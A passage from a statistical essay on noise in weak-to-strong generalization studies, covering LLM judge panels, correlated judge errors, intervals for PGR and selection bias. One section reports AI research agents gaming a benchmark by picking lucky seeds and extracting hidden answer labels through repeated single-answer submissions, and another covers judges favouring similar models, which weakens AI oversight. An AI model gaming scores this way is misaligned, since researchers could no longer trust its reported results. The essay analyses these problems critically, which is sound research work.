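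Alpha also counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement, although such a difference would cancel in PGR. That hardly matters here, because the judges' average scores were within 0.3 points of each other and they disagreed mainly about particular answers. The judges also had the official reference answer. When the researchers withheld it, the panel's alpha fell to 0.47, so judges of open-ended tasks, who rarely have a reference answer, may well disagree more.

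Despite high agreement, the judges did not cover the range of expert opinion. Three answers reached the right conclusion without citing a decisive section of the law, and the grading rules do not specify the penalty for that. One human examiner gave them 1, 1 and 2, while the other two gave 6 to 8. Of the 26 language models that graded the same answers, 22 scored at or near the lenient reading, and none consistently adopted the strict one. If a student model tends to leave out such steps and the ceiling model doesn't, any panel drawn from these 26 models would probably rate the student higher than the strict examiner would.

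### The case for panels

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing one large judge with several smaller ones from different companies. The panel consisted of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. These models, GPT-4 (the usual judge at the time) and human annotators all checked answers to factual questions against a reference answer. The table shows agreement with the annotators as Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Fleiss' kappa.

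| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best single panel member | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets at about one seventh of the cost. It only barely beat its best member, and on HotpotQA one member, Haiku, did better than the panel. GPT-4 did poorly on Natural Questions partly because of its prompt template. Telling GPT-4 not to "overthink" raised its kappa to 0.725.

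Verga and colleagues also report a result that is more relevant to PGR. For each model under test, they subtracted the accuracy based on human annotation from the accuracy based on the judge. Equal differences for all models would cancel in PGR, but on a version of HotpotQA that requires several searches, the differences had a standard deviation across models of 6.1 percentage points for GPT-3.5, the judge whose differences varied most, and 2.2 for the panel. In the narrow example, judge errors that varied this much across the three arms of a weak-to-strong study would add a standard error of about 0.75 to PGR with GPT-3.5 as the judge and 0.27 with the panel. The real figures are probably lower, because the arms of one study resemble each other more than models from different companies do.

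Later tests were less favourable to panels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared a panel of nine models from seven families with its own best member on four datasets. Three of the datasets test inference, for example whether one sentence follows from another, and have 100 human labels per item. On the fourth, RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two answers. The panel was 0.2 points more accurate than the best judge on one inference dataset, but less accurate on the other two (by 6.5 and 2.5 points) and on RewardBench (by 2.8 points).

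### How many independent judges a panel contains

Panels disappoint when their members make the same mistakes. Suppose each of m judges makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation r. The variance of their summed errors is mσ² for the judges themselves plus m(m − 1)rσ² for the pairs. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the panel's average:

variance = (σ² / m) × [1 + (m − 1) r]

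With independent errors, k judges would have a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

k = m / [1 + (m − 1) r]

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 9 / 5.8, or about 1.6, independent judges. As m grows, k approaches 1/r, so at this correlation even a thousand judges are equivalent to fewer than 1.7 independent ones.

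To measure r, researchers give several judges the same items and record a 1 for each wrong verdict and a 0 for each right one, according to human labels or an answer key. They correlate these records for every pair of judges and average the results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Kohli, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) did this with current models.

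| Panel | Task | Average r | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, seven families (Kohli) | Inference | 0.33 to 0.39 | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| The same nine | RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Five small open models, two templates each (Hossain and colleagues) | RewardBench | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | RewardBench | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| The same three | Safety preferences | 0.60 | 1.4 |
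| 32 models (Li and colleagues) | Inference | 0.43 to 0.49 | 2.0 to 2.2 |

(The correlations in the last row follow from the effective numbers.) The panel of 32 was worth no more than the panel of nine.

Some items are hard for everyone, which would make judges' errors correlate even if the judges had nothing else in common. Kohli tested this by shuffling each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar extent. The correlation on one inference dataset dropped from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty of this kind explains little of the original correlation. Hossain and colleagues instead used the small models' errors to adjust for difficulty, and the correlation between leading models on RewardBench stayed at about 0.47.

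Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Capability seems to matter more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and pairs of accurate models did so more often. Even using a different type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and two "decision models", a separate kind of automatic judge.

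If judges' errors on whole arms were as correlated as their errors on single items, using three leading models with r = 0.56 instead of one would reduce the judge's contribution to the standard error of PGR by 16%. Three independent judges would reduce it by 42%. The assumption is uncertain because none of these studies reports the correlation between judges' net errors on each arm, which is the one that matters for PGR. If all the judges overrate fluent answers equally, their arm-level errors are almost perfectly correlated, and averaging them would barely reduce the error.

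Correlated votes also distort significance tests, because three judges' verdicts on 500 prompts are not 1,500 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 RewardBench items and tested whether the ten small-model judges preferred the better answers. On one category of items, counting each vote separately gave a significant result in 79% of samples, while counting each item once gave one in 52%.

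### Judges that favour similar models

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. They gave 39 models 8,707 exam questions in both multiple-choice and free-text form. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges, where similarity means giving the same answers more often than the two models' accuracies alone would produce. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

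All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, since accurate models resemble accurate judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, and similarity affected the smaller judges' scores more. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice form, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

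The preference on such questions probably arises because a judge without an answer key tends to approve a wrong answer if it would make the same mistake, and to reject a right answer if it would have got the question wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that judges underrated models more accurate than themselves for this reason. Neither experiment tests whether the preference is equally strong on tasks with no single right answer, where shared style may matter more than shared mistakes.

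In a weak-to-strong study, a gold judge from the same family as the student and the ceiling probably resembles both. If it gives each three extra points in the narrow example, PGR rises from 0.6 to 0.69. But if training on the supervisor's labels makes the student less like the judge, so that the student gains only one point while the ceiling gains three, PGR falls to 0.54. Knowing that the judge shares a family with the student and the ceiling is therefore not enough to predict whether the measured PGR will be too high or too low.

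Rescoring the stored answers with a judge from another family can reveal this preference, which re-runs would not. If PGR changes by more than re-run noise can explain, at least one of the judges distorts the ratio. An unchanged PGR does not rule out a bias that both judges share.

Researchers also have a reason to mix model families within a study, because Goel and colleagues found that students gained more from supervisors less similar to themselves. In such a study, a judge related to the supervisor would raise W, and perhaps S to a lesser extent, while a judge related to the student would raise S and C. A judge from a third family avoids the most obvious bias, though models from different families can still be similar.

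### One strong judge or a mixed panel

Researchers disagree about whether to rely on the most accurate judge or to add weaker judges that make different mistakes. The argument for adding weaker judges is that their errors are nearly independent of the leading models' errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between the two groups' errors on RewardBench. Adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the panel's effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

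It remained unclear which panel is more accurate. On 400 RewardBench items, the majority vote of three leading models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) was right 93.3% of the time and that of the mixed panel of eleven 91.5%, a difference of seven items. On 300 safety items, the mixed panel was right more often, 71.3% to 68.0%, a difference of ten items. But the three leading models averaged 71% individually on those items, so the mixed panel did no better than a typical one of them.

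Li and colleagues built panels of five and seven judges from the most accurate of their 32 models, then replaced one or two judges with models ranked 15th or lower. The best replacements raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and raised the panel's effective size, measured by the variety of its errors, by 25% to 56%. The improvement came from removing strong judges that duplicated each other. However, they searched thousands of possible panels and used the same 1,000 items to choose and score them, so some of the accuracy gain, which amounts to one to eleven items, is probably luck.

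The best single judge usually outperforms a panel, but researchers have to identify it. In Kohli's experiments, the best judge was Qwen3-32B on one inference dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another, and choosing between them required human labels for each task. Without such labels, a panel protects against picking a poor judge.

Weak judges are riskier in a weak-to-strong study than in a general comparison of chatbots, unless researchers first check that the judges' mistakes differ from the supervisor's. A small judge that resembles the supervisor may approve mistakes that the student copied from the supervisor, which would make PGR too high. Two or three strong judges from model families not used in any arm are more defensible, even if they are equivalent to only about one and a half independent judges.

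### Majority vote, averaging and weighting

Averaging and voting can preserve different amounts of the gap between arms. For example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 preserves 70% of any true difference in win rates (b = 0.7). The table shows b for a panel of three such judges under three rules.

| Rule | b with independent errors | b with identical errors |
|---|---|---|
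| Average the three verdicts | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Majority vote | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Count a win only if all three agree | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Averaging never improves b, but it makes each prompt's score less noisy. Majority voting improves b by correcting isolated mistakes, and the benefit disappears if the judges err together. Real panels are closer to that case than to independent errors. The three leading models in Hossain and colleagues' study averaged 92% accuracy on RewardBench, and voting raised that to 93.3%. If their errors had been independent, voting would have raised it to about 98%.

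Voting makes more difference when a panel includes weak judges. On the same items, the mixed panel's members averaged 78% accuracy, while their majority vote was 91.5% accurate. If the judges err equally in both directions, averaging their verdicts would preserve about 56% of a gap in win rates, while voting would preserve about 83%.

*Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) uses unanimity to decide whether to accept computer-generated database queries, where the main danger is letting a faulty one through. Unanimity is less suited to a PGR study, where false losses distort the scores as much as false wins.

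A panel's ratings can be combined by taking their mean or median. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) averaged three judges' scores and found no clear advantage in using the median, because the judges agreed closely.

Researchers can also give more accurate judges more weight. Kohli compared a simple majority vote with two ways of doing this. Accuracy weighting uses human labels to measure each judge's accuracy. The Dawid-Skene method needs no labels, because it estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement among judges. The table shows accuracy in percent.

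| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Accuracy weighting | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |

Neither method helped much. On MNLI, the judges' error rates ranged only from 28% to 36%, which left little reason to weight them differently. Dawid-Skene assumes that judges err independently, so it can treat an error they share as the correct label. Weights based on the correlations were unstable and did better than a majority vote on RewardBench but worse on AlphaNLI. Hossain and colleagues likewise found no correlation-based rule that consistently did better than a plain majority.

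Researchers can also weight the judges without human labels by averaging each arm's scores across judges and then computing a single ratio, as with templates. This gives little weight to a judge that measures only a small gap. Suppose one judge measures a gain of 0.06 over a gap of 0.10, and another a gain of 0.03 over a gap of 0.03. Their PGRs are 0.6 and 1.0, which average 0.8, but the averaged scores give 0.09 / 0.13, or 0.69. This method also gives more weight to a judge that exaggerates the gap because it prefers the ceiling's style, so the separate PGRs are worth reporting alongside the combined one.

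## What published weak-to-strong studies show about noise

Many weak-to-strong studies avoid judges by choosing tasks with correct answers. Their PGRs can still be very noisy, because the gaps are often small and researchers often report the best of many runs.

### The original study and a replication

Burns and colleagues found much higher PGR on their 22 language tasks than in reward modelling, where a model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. On the language tasks, the median PGR was often above 0.5 for the largest students. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it was only about 0.25, but it rose to nearly 0.8 when training also rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions. In reward modelling, PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2.

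A single PGR of 0.1 is hard to distinguish from zero. With a ten-point gap and model accuracy of about 70%, the 95% interval would exclude zero only after roughly 15,000 test comparisons with independent errors. Burns and colleagues have stronger evidence than a single PGR because students beat their supervisors in almost all pairings of model sizes. It is much less certain whether a particular pair recovered 5% or 15% of the gap.

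Burns and colleagues also compared the student at the end of training with the version saved during training that was most accurate on the correct test labels. The best version's PGR was typically about 5 percentage points higher in reward modelling and 15 points higher on the language tasks. Some of this gain is real, because students that train for too long start to copy their supervisor's mistakes. The rest is luck, and they acknowledge in a footnote that the best accuracies may be slightly too high because the evaluations are noisy. They don't count this as a valid training method, since it needs the labels that the student is supposed to do without.

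The paper's chart of these gains on the language tasks has error bars of one standard error, taken over all tasks and model pairs. The bars describe how much PGR varies between tasks and pairs, not the uncertainty of any one PGR, which depends on the noise in its three scores. Readers can't easily work out that uncertainty, because the paper replaces dataset names with numbers in its detailed charts for confidentiality.

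The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. It used 25 datasets and scored models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On four datasets, all three arms scored above 0.999. The gap on these datasets is less than 0.001, which makes any PGR meaningless, and EleutherAI left them out. PGR was positive on the other 21.

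The replication's evidence for the confidence reward was less clear. The reward helped on 16 of the 21 datasets, but a t-test on the average improvement gave p = 0.135, and a rank-based test gave p = 0.079. A test that counts only wins and losses would give a significant result (p = 0.013), so the five losses must have tended to be larger than the wins. EleutherAI calls the evidence weak, which seems right, because choosing the most favourable of three tests afterwards would be another way of reporting a lucky result.

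In other experiments, EleutherAI trained simple classifiers on the strong model's internal activity. One of its graphs cuts off some extremely low PGRs, which could result from poor classifiers, small performance gaps or both.

### Small gaps on tasks with answer keys

Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, tried to improve weak labels by asking the supervisor several versions of each question and dropping the questions on which its answers varied most. One of their supervisors, Mistral-7B, was about as good as the student's ceiling, Llama3-8B. It outscored the ceiling on two of four tasks, and they marked PGR as invalid for those tasks. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the supervisor scored 89.4%, the ceiling 89.1% and the filtered student 90.0%. The formula would give this student a PGR of −2, although it outscored both the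 supervisor and the ceiling.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the same supervisor scored 11.6% and the ceiling scored 12.6%. Because the gap is positive, the paper reports PGRs, which range from −2.43 to −1.07. If the models answered the benchmark's usual 1,319 test questions, the gap is 13 questions, and its standard error is 1.3 percentage points, which is larger than the gap. Even if the ceiling is truly one point better, it would score below the supervisor in about a fifth of repeated tests, and the paper would then have marked these PGRs as invalid too. Excluding only negative gaps therefore keeps small positive gaps that are just as uninformative.

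A very low PGR can also reflect a real failure. Guo and Yang report a PGR of −2.44 for a student that Llama2-7B supervised on a test of moral judgement. That student scored 18.5 points below its supervisor, and the gap between the supervisor and the strong ceiling was 7.5 points. The GSM8K student had almost the same PGR, −2.43, but scored only 2.4 points below its supervisor, with a gap of one point. The difference between the two cases is clear from the accuracies.

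In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) used three supervisors for the same strong model, Llama2-70B. They concluded that the variation in PGR between supervisors does "not provide meaningful insights" and used accuracy in their main results. Noise can explain much of that variation on MATH, where they tested 500 competition problems. The table shows their students' scores after plain training on all the weak labels. Some scores are calculated from the published PGRs, and the standard errors assume independent errors.

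| Supervisor | W | S | C | Gap D | PGR | Standard error of PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4.4% | 5.8% | 17.8% | 13.4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2B | 11.6% | 10.0% | 17.8% | 6.2 | −0.26 | 0.37 |
| Mistral-7B | 13.6% | 14.4% | 17.8% | 4.2 | 0.19 | 0.48 |

The apparently large differences between the three PGRs are well within the noise. The gap-to-noise ratios are 6.9, 2.8 and 1.8, and the last two are low enough that the standard errors for those supervisors are only rough estimates.

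On GSM8K, which has more questions and wider gaps, plain training gave a PGR of 0.22 with Llama2-7B as the supervisor and 0.08 with Gemma-2B. The difference is about 2.5 standard errors, so it probably reflects something about the supervisors, the training or both, and not only noise.

### 500 questions and 5,000

Researchers rarely test the same student models on both a small and a large set of questions. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) did so in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* after noticing that one question on a 500-question test is worth 0.2 percentage points, which could matter when the gap is small. They trained DeepSeek 67B on answers from DeepSeek 7B, then tested 13 versions of the student on 500 MATH questions and again on 5,000.

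| | 500 questions | 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's score | 11.4% | 9.34% |
| Ceiling's score | 19.6% | 20.12% |
| Gap | 8.2 points | 10.78 points |
| Standard error of the gap | 2.3 points | 0.7 points |
| Gap-to-noise ratio | 3.6 | 15 |
| Average PGR of the 13 students | 1.03 | 0.92 |
| Students that beat the ceiling | 7 | 3 |

(The standard errors, ratios and averages are calculated from the published scores, treating errors as independent.)

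PGR was higher on the smaller test for 12 of the 13 students. The students share a supervisor and a ceiling, so an error in the measured gap between the two affects all 13 PGRs. Similar PGRs from one small test are therefore not independent confirmations.

Shi and colleagues attribute the lower PGRs on 5,000 questions to the supervisor's lower score. But the error formula multiplies the supervisor's error by (1 − PGR), which is close to zero when PGR is close to 1. Changing only the supervisor's score from 11.4% to 9.34% lowers the average PGR by less than 0.01. The higher ceiling score accounts for another 0.05 of the fall, and the students' lower scores account for the remaining 0.05.

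They conclude that 500 questions are a reliable substitute for 5,000. This holds for their main comparison, because the best students scored around 21% on both tests, well above the 16.8% that a conventionally trained student scored on the 500-question test. But the smaller test is not a reliable way to check whether students beat the ceiling. The highest PGR on 500 questions was 1.27. On 5,000 questions, the same student's PGR was 1.07, and its lead over the ceiling was 0.8 points with a standard error of 0.8.

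The gap was also small in their other main experiments with Llama 3, where an 8-billion-parameter model supervised one with 70 billion. The gap-to-noise ratio was 3.3 on 500 MATH questions and 3.4 on GSM8K's 1,319 questions. Both are below four, the minimum that Freedman and colleagues' work on clinical trials suggests for PGR. With DeepSeek on GSM8K, where the gap was 27 points, the ratio was 15, so the number of questions alone was a poor guide to precision in these experiments.

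### Picking the best student

Shi and colleagues' method requires choosing two thresholds for filtering the training data. The supervisor answers each question ten times, and the first threshold sets how often those answers must agree for the question to stay in the training set. The student then answers the discarded questions, and the second threshold filters those answers. For Llama 3 on GSM8K, they tested 16 combinations of the two thresholds. PGR ranged from 0.82 to 1.21 and averaged 1.04, and they report the highest value as their main result.

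Choosing the highest score inflates PGR even if every student is equally good, because the winner is usually the one with the luckiest test errors. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the best of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors too high. In the narrow example from earlier, with 500 prompts and a gap of 0.10, the student's score has a standard error of 0.022, so

inflation ≈ 1.54 × 0.022 / 0.10 ≈ 0.34

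A study would then report a PGR of about 0.94 for ten students whose true PGR is 0.6. The next table gives the inflation for other numbers of students, with the supervisor and ceiling scores held fixed.

| Equally good students tested | Narrow gap (D = 0.10) | Wide gap (D = 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

Students that answer the same prompts tend to share some errors, which reduces the inflation. With a correlation of 0.5, the best of ten would be too high by 0.24 in the narrow case. In Shi and colleagues' results for Llama 3 on GSM8K, the best combination exceeded the average by 0.16. The best of sixteen equally good students would lead by that much through luck if their errors had a correlation of about 0.8, which is plausible for such similar models. The thresholds may therefore make no difference within this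 range.

Students do differ, so part of a winner's lead is usually real and the rest is luck. Testing the winner again on new prompts separates the two, because luck on the first set does not carry over. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, but as a similar precaution they kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

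### Agents that search for a higher PGR

Wen and colleagues ran this kind of search on a much larger scale. They picked Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student partly because the performance gap between them is large. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat preference task and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked in parallel for five days and reached 0.97, using a total of 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000.

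The tests used correct labels instead of a judge, so the danger was selecting methods by their test scores. Wen and colleagues say that unlimited submissions effectively turned the test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. A cap on submissions suppressed the problem only when it was very low, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. At any practical cap, the agents budgeted their submissions and used the same tricks.

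Two of those tricks were choosing lucky seeds, described earlier, and extracting the correct labels from the scores. To extract labels, an agent submitted its predictions, changed a single answer and submitted again. If PGR rose, the new answer was correct, and if it fell, the old one was. This works because the supervisor's and ceiling's scores stay fixed and scoring against an answer key adds no noise, so changing even one answer visibly changes PGR. Agents used this method on the five answers they were least sure of.

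Selection could explain nearly all of the rise from 0.23 to 0.97 in a study like the narrow example, where picking the best of 1,000 equally good students would add about 0.72. With a wide performance gap, it would add only 0.18, which is a good reason to choose models that are far apart. These figures cover a single round of selection, but in the extreme case agents selected seeds over several rounds.

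Results on other tasks are better evidence, because luck on the chat questions could not have raised those scores. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that the agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematical solutions and 0.47 on checking code. The code score is still about twice what the human-tuned methods achieved. The researchers could adjust the method's numerical settings for each new task, so some selection remained, but much less than on the chat task. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics and made performance worse on code.

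Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the held-out test score by 0.5 points, which they describe as within the noise floor. They suspect that their simple way of reading the model's preferences limited the gain. The result is weak evidence in either direction, because half a point is very hard to detect. If the score is an accuracy of around 70%, a test would need about 67,000 items for a 0.5-point difference to equal two standard errors, or half as many if the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5.

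The two accounts differ on which method was tested in production. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, while Wen and colleagues describe it as one of the top performers and list a PGR of 0.78 for it on the chat task. If Wen and colleagues are right, the production test provides little evidence about the method that reached 0.97.

### Studies that use judges or gold reward models

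Some tasks with free-form output still need no judge. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) trains agents to shop on a simulated website and carry out tasks in text-based worlds, and scores them by the environment's reward. One student also outscored its ceiling model on the science tasks of ScienceWorld. The paper reports recovering up to 39.4% of the ceiling model's performance. This may not equal a PGR of 0.39, because a percentage of the ceiling's score does not subtract the supervisor's score, as PGR does.

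The table lists six weak-to-strong studies that score free-form replies with a judge or a gold reward model. Five of them also appeared in the first section. The sample is small, and there are certainly other such studies. The last column gives the detail of each study most relevant to noise.

| Study | How it scores answers | Detail that bears on noise |
|---|---|---|
| *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* | GPT-4o rates content and style from 1 to 10 | Each score averages ten ratings |
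| *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* | GPT-4 compares answers with a reference, on about 805 prompts for AlpacaEval2 | GPT-5 rescored the models |
| *Weak-to-Strong Search* | gpt-4-turbo compares answers with its own | A correction offsets the preference for long answers |
| *W2S-AlignTree* | Gold reward models | Two different reward models |
| *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* | Ratings from 1 to 10 | 100 examples from each of two benchmarks |
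| *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence* | Gold reward model | Results for three preference datasets |

The precautions in the table address re-run noise or a judge's biases, but none of them makes up for a small sample. If we assume that ratings on a 1-to-10 scale have a standard deviation of two points, the average over 100 answers has a standard error of 0.2. A gap of one rating point would then have a gap-to-noise ratio of 3.5, lower than in Shi and colleagues' 500-question test.

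Even AlpacaEval2's 805 prompts may be too few to show that a student outperforms its supervisor. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, the student had a win rate of 17.2% and its supervisor 14.3%. If we treat these as simple proportions with independent errors, the difference is only 1.6 standard errors. The strong model's win rate was 30.2% before training, and the drop to 17.2% is about six standard errors, so the harm from training is much better established than the gain over the supervisor. With a hypothetical ceiling of 35%, the student's PGR would be 0.14, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.30.

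*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) raises the question of what counts as the ceiling. In one experiment, OPT-1.3B was trained on preference labels from either people or OPT-125M, a model about a tenth of its size. Averaged over the datasets, the student's gold reward accuracy (a score based on a gold reward model) was 65.67 with human labels, 66.70 with all of the weak model's labels, and 70.03 with only the 30% of labels about which the weak model was most confident.

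If the model trained on human labels is the ceiling, both students beat it, and their PGRs depend mainly on how far the supervisor falls below the ceiling's score of 65.67. A supervisor that scored 60 would give the students PGRs of 1.2 and 1.8, while one that scored 64 would give them 1.6 and 3.6. The model may not be a true ceiling, though, because people disagree about which reply is better and their labels may not be the best available. The raw scores describe this result more clearly than PGR would.

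## Statistical methods: intervals, sample sizes and what to report

The simple 95% interval for PGR in the narrow example, 0.06 to 1.14, is symmetric around 0.6. The true uncertainty is asymmetric, because underestimating the gap changes PGR more than overestimating it by the same amount. Fieller's method accounts for this by never dividing by the measured gap.

### Fieller's interval

The method tests one candidate value at a time. If the true PGR is r, the student's true score lies the fraction r of the way from the supervisor's to the ceiling's, so the expression

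S − (1 − r) W − r C

should differ from zero only through noise. With independent errors, its standard error is √[Var(S) + (1 − r)² Var(W) + r² Var(C)]. The 95% set contains every r for which the expression is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. Here are five candidates for the narrow example:

| Candidate r | Value of the expression | Standard error | Distance from zero, in standard errors | In the 95% set? |
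|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.07 | 0.033 | 2.13 | No |
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.031 | 1.92 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.027 | 0 | Yes |
| 1.2 | −0.06 | 0.035 | 1.71 | Yes |
| 1.4 | −0.08 | 0.039 | 2.03 | No |

The exact limits, from the quadratic equation in Franz, are −0.02 and 1.35. The simple interval excludes 1.2 because it uses the standard error at 0.6 for every candidate value. In the wide example, both methods give 0.47 to 0.73 when rounded to two decimals.

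When all arms answer the same prompts, the standard error should again include the correlations between the arms' scores. With a correlation of 0.5, Fieller's interval for the narrow example shrinks to 0.20–1.05.

### When the interval has no end

For very large values of r, the expression is roughly r times the gap, and its standard error is roughly r times the gap's standard error. Whether the method can reject such values therefore depends on the gap-to-noise ratio. If that ratio is below 1.96, the method cannot reject arbitrarily large values of r, so the 95% set is unbounded.

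von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, distinguish two kinds of unbounded set. The first contains every number. This happens on the task from earlier with scores of 0.40, 0.43 and 0.45, where the gap-to-noise ratio is 1.6. The second kind excludes a stretch in the middle. If the student on that task had scored 0.50, above its ceiling, the set would contain everything below −5.9 and everything above 0.85. The student clearly beats its supervisor, so PGR can be negative only if the ceiling is truly worse than the supervisor. A reader who can rule that out may conclude that PGR is at least 0.85, but can put no upper limit on it.

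An unbounded Fieller set means that the study did not measure the gap precisely enough to express the student's gain as a share of it, not that the student failed. For example, the published result for Mistral-7B on 500 MATH problems has a PGR of 0.19 and a gap-to-noise ratio of 1.8. Fieller's set for this result contains every number, although the simple interval, which runs from about −0.75 to 1.13, makes the measurement look poor but usable.

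Von Luxburg and Franz cite proofs that the coverage of any method that always gives finite limits can fall arbitrarily far below the stated 95%. Lowering the confidence level is a sounder way to get finite limits. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) shows that finite intervals with guaranteed coverage are possible up to a confidence level that depends on the denominator. For Mistral-7B, a 90% Fieller interval is finite but runs from −3.0 to 1.2. Finite intervals can also be very wide when the denominator only just differs from zero. In one set of laboratory data that Franz reanalysed, Fieller's upper limit was 498, while every other method put it below 10.

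Some papers report intervals for the student's gain and for the gap but not the verdicts used to compute them. Von Luxburg and Franz show that dividing the first interval by the second is safe if each has a confidence level of 97.5%, although the resulting interval is wider than necessary. In the narrow example, that interval is −0.34 to 4.36.

### A bootstrap for all three arms

The formulas above need the variances and covariances of the three scores. A bootstrap can estimate them from stored verdicts. Ayyagari used one for leaderboards that resamples prompts for both models together and then draws a judge run within each prompt. Extended to PGR and to several answers per prompt, it has these steps:

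1. Draw 500 prompts at random from the 500, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Use the same draw for all three arms.
2. For each drawn prompt and each arm, pick one of the stored answers at random.
3. For each of those answers, pick one of the judge's runs at random.
4. Calculate W, S and C, and save the gain S − W and the gap C − W.
5. Repeat several thousand times. (Ayyagari used 20,000 repetitions.)
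6. Calculate the variances and the covariance of the saved gains and gaps, and use them in Fieller's method.

Drawing prompts separately for each arm would discard the correlation between arms and usually make the interval too wide. Steps 2 and 3 give the uncertainty of a study with one answer and one verdict per prompt. If the reported score averages all the stored answers and runs, resampling prompts alone is enough, because the scatter between prompts already includes the answer and run noise that remains after averaging.

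A more obvious procedure is to calculate PGR in every repetition and take the middle 95% of the values. This works well when the gap is wide but fails when it is near zero, because a measured gap of 0.001 can become −0.001 in the next repetition, moving PGR from a huge positive value to a huge negative one. At a gap-to-noise ratio of 1.6, about one repetition in 18 has a negative gap. The extreme values then fall at the wrong end of the distribution, and the interval is finite when it should be unbounded. Franz considers this standard bootstrap safe only if the denominator is more than three times its standard error.

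Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated evaluations with fewer than 100 items and found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly every setting. No bootstrap method reached 95% coverage, even with 100 items, for differences between two sets of pass-or-fail results on the same items.

### Training seeds need their own level

The training seed does not vary from prompt to prompt, so the six steps leave it out. If a study has several trained models per arm, an added first step can draw among them. That step has to draw each supervisor together with the students trained on its labels, because a new supervisor produces new labels.

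Resampling seeds gives false precision when there are only a few. Suppose three students from different seeds score 0.44, 0.46 and 0.48. The bootstrap draws three scores with replacement, so it picks the lowest all three times in 1 of 27 resamples, and the highest equally often. Each is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end, so the interval is the full range from 0.44 to 0.48. But three scores all fall on the same side of the long-run median a quarter of the time, so the range contains the median only 75% of the time.

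The t-distribution is better suited to so few seeds. For three seeds, it replaces the factor of 1.96 with 4.30, which gives 0.46 ± 0.05 for the average student. With a gap of 0.10, the PGR is 0.6 ± 0.5 from seed variation alone. Ten seeds with the same spread would give 0.6 ± 0.14. The same limits apply to templates and judges, and a study with two or three of each is better off reporting every result than an interval.

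### How many prompts a study needs

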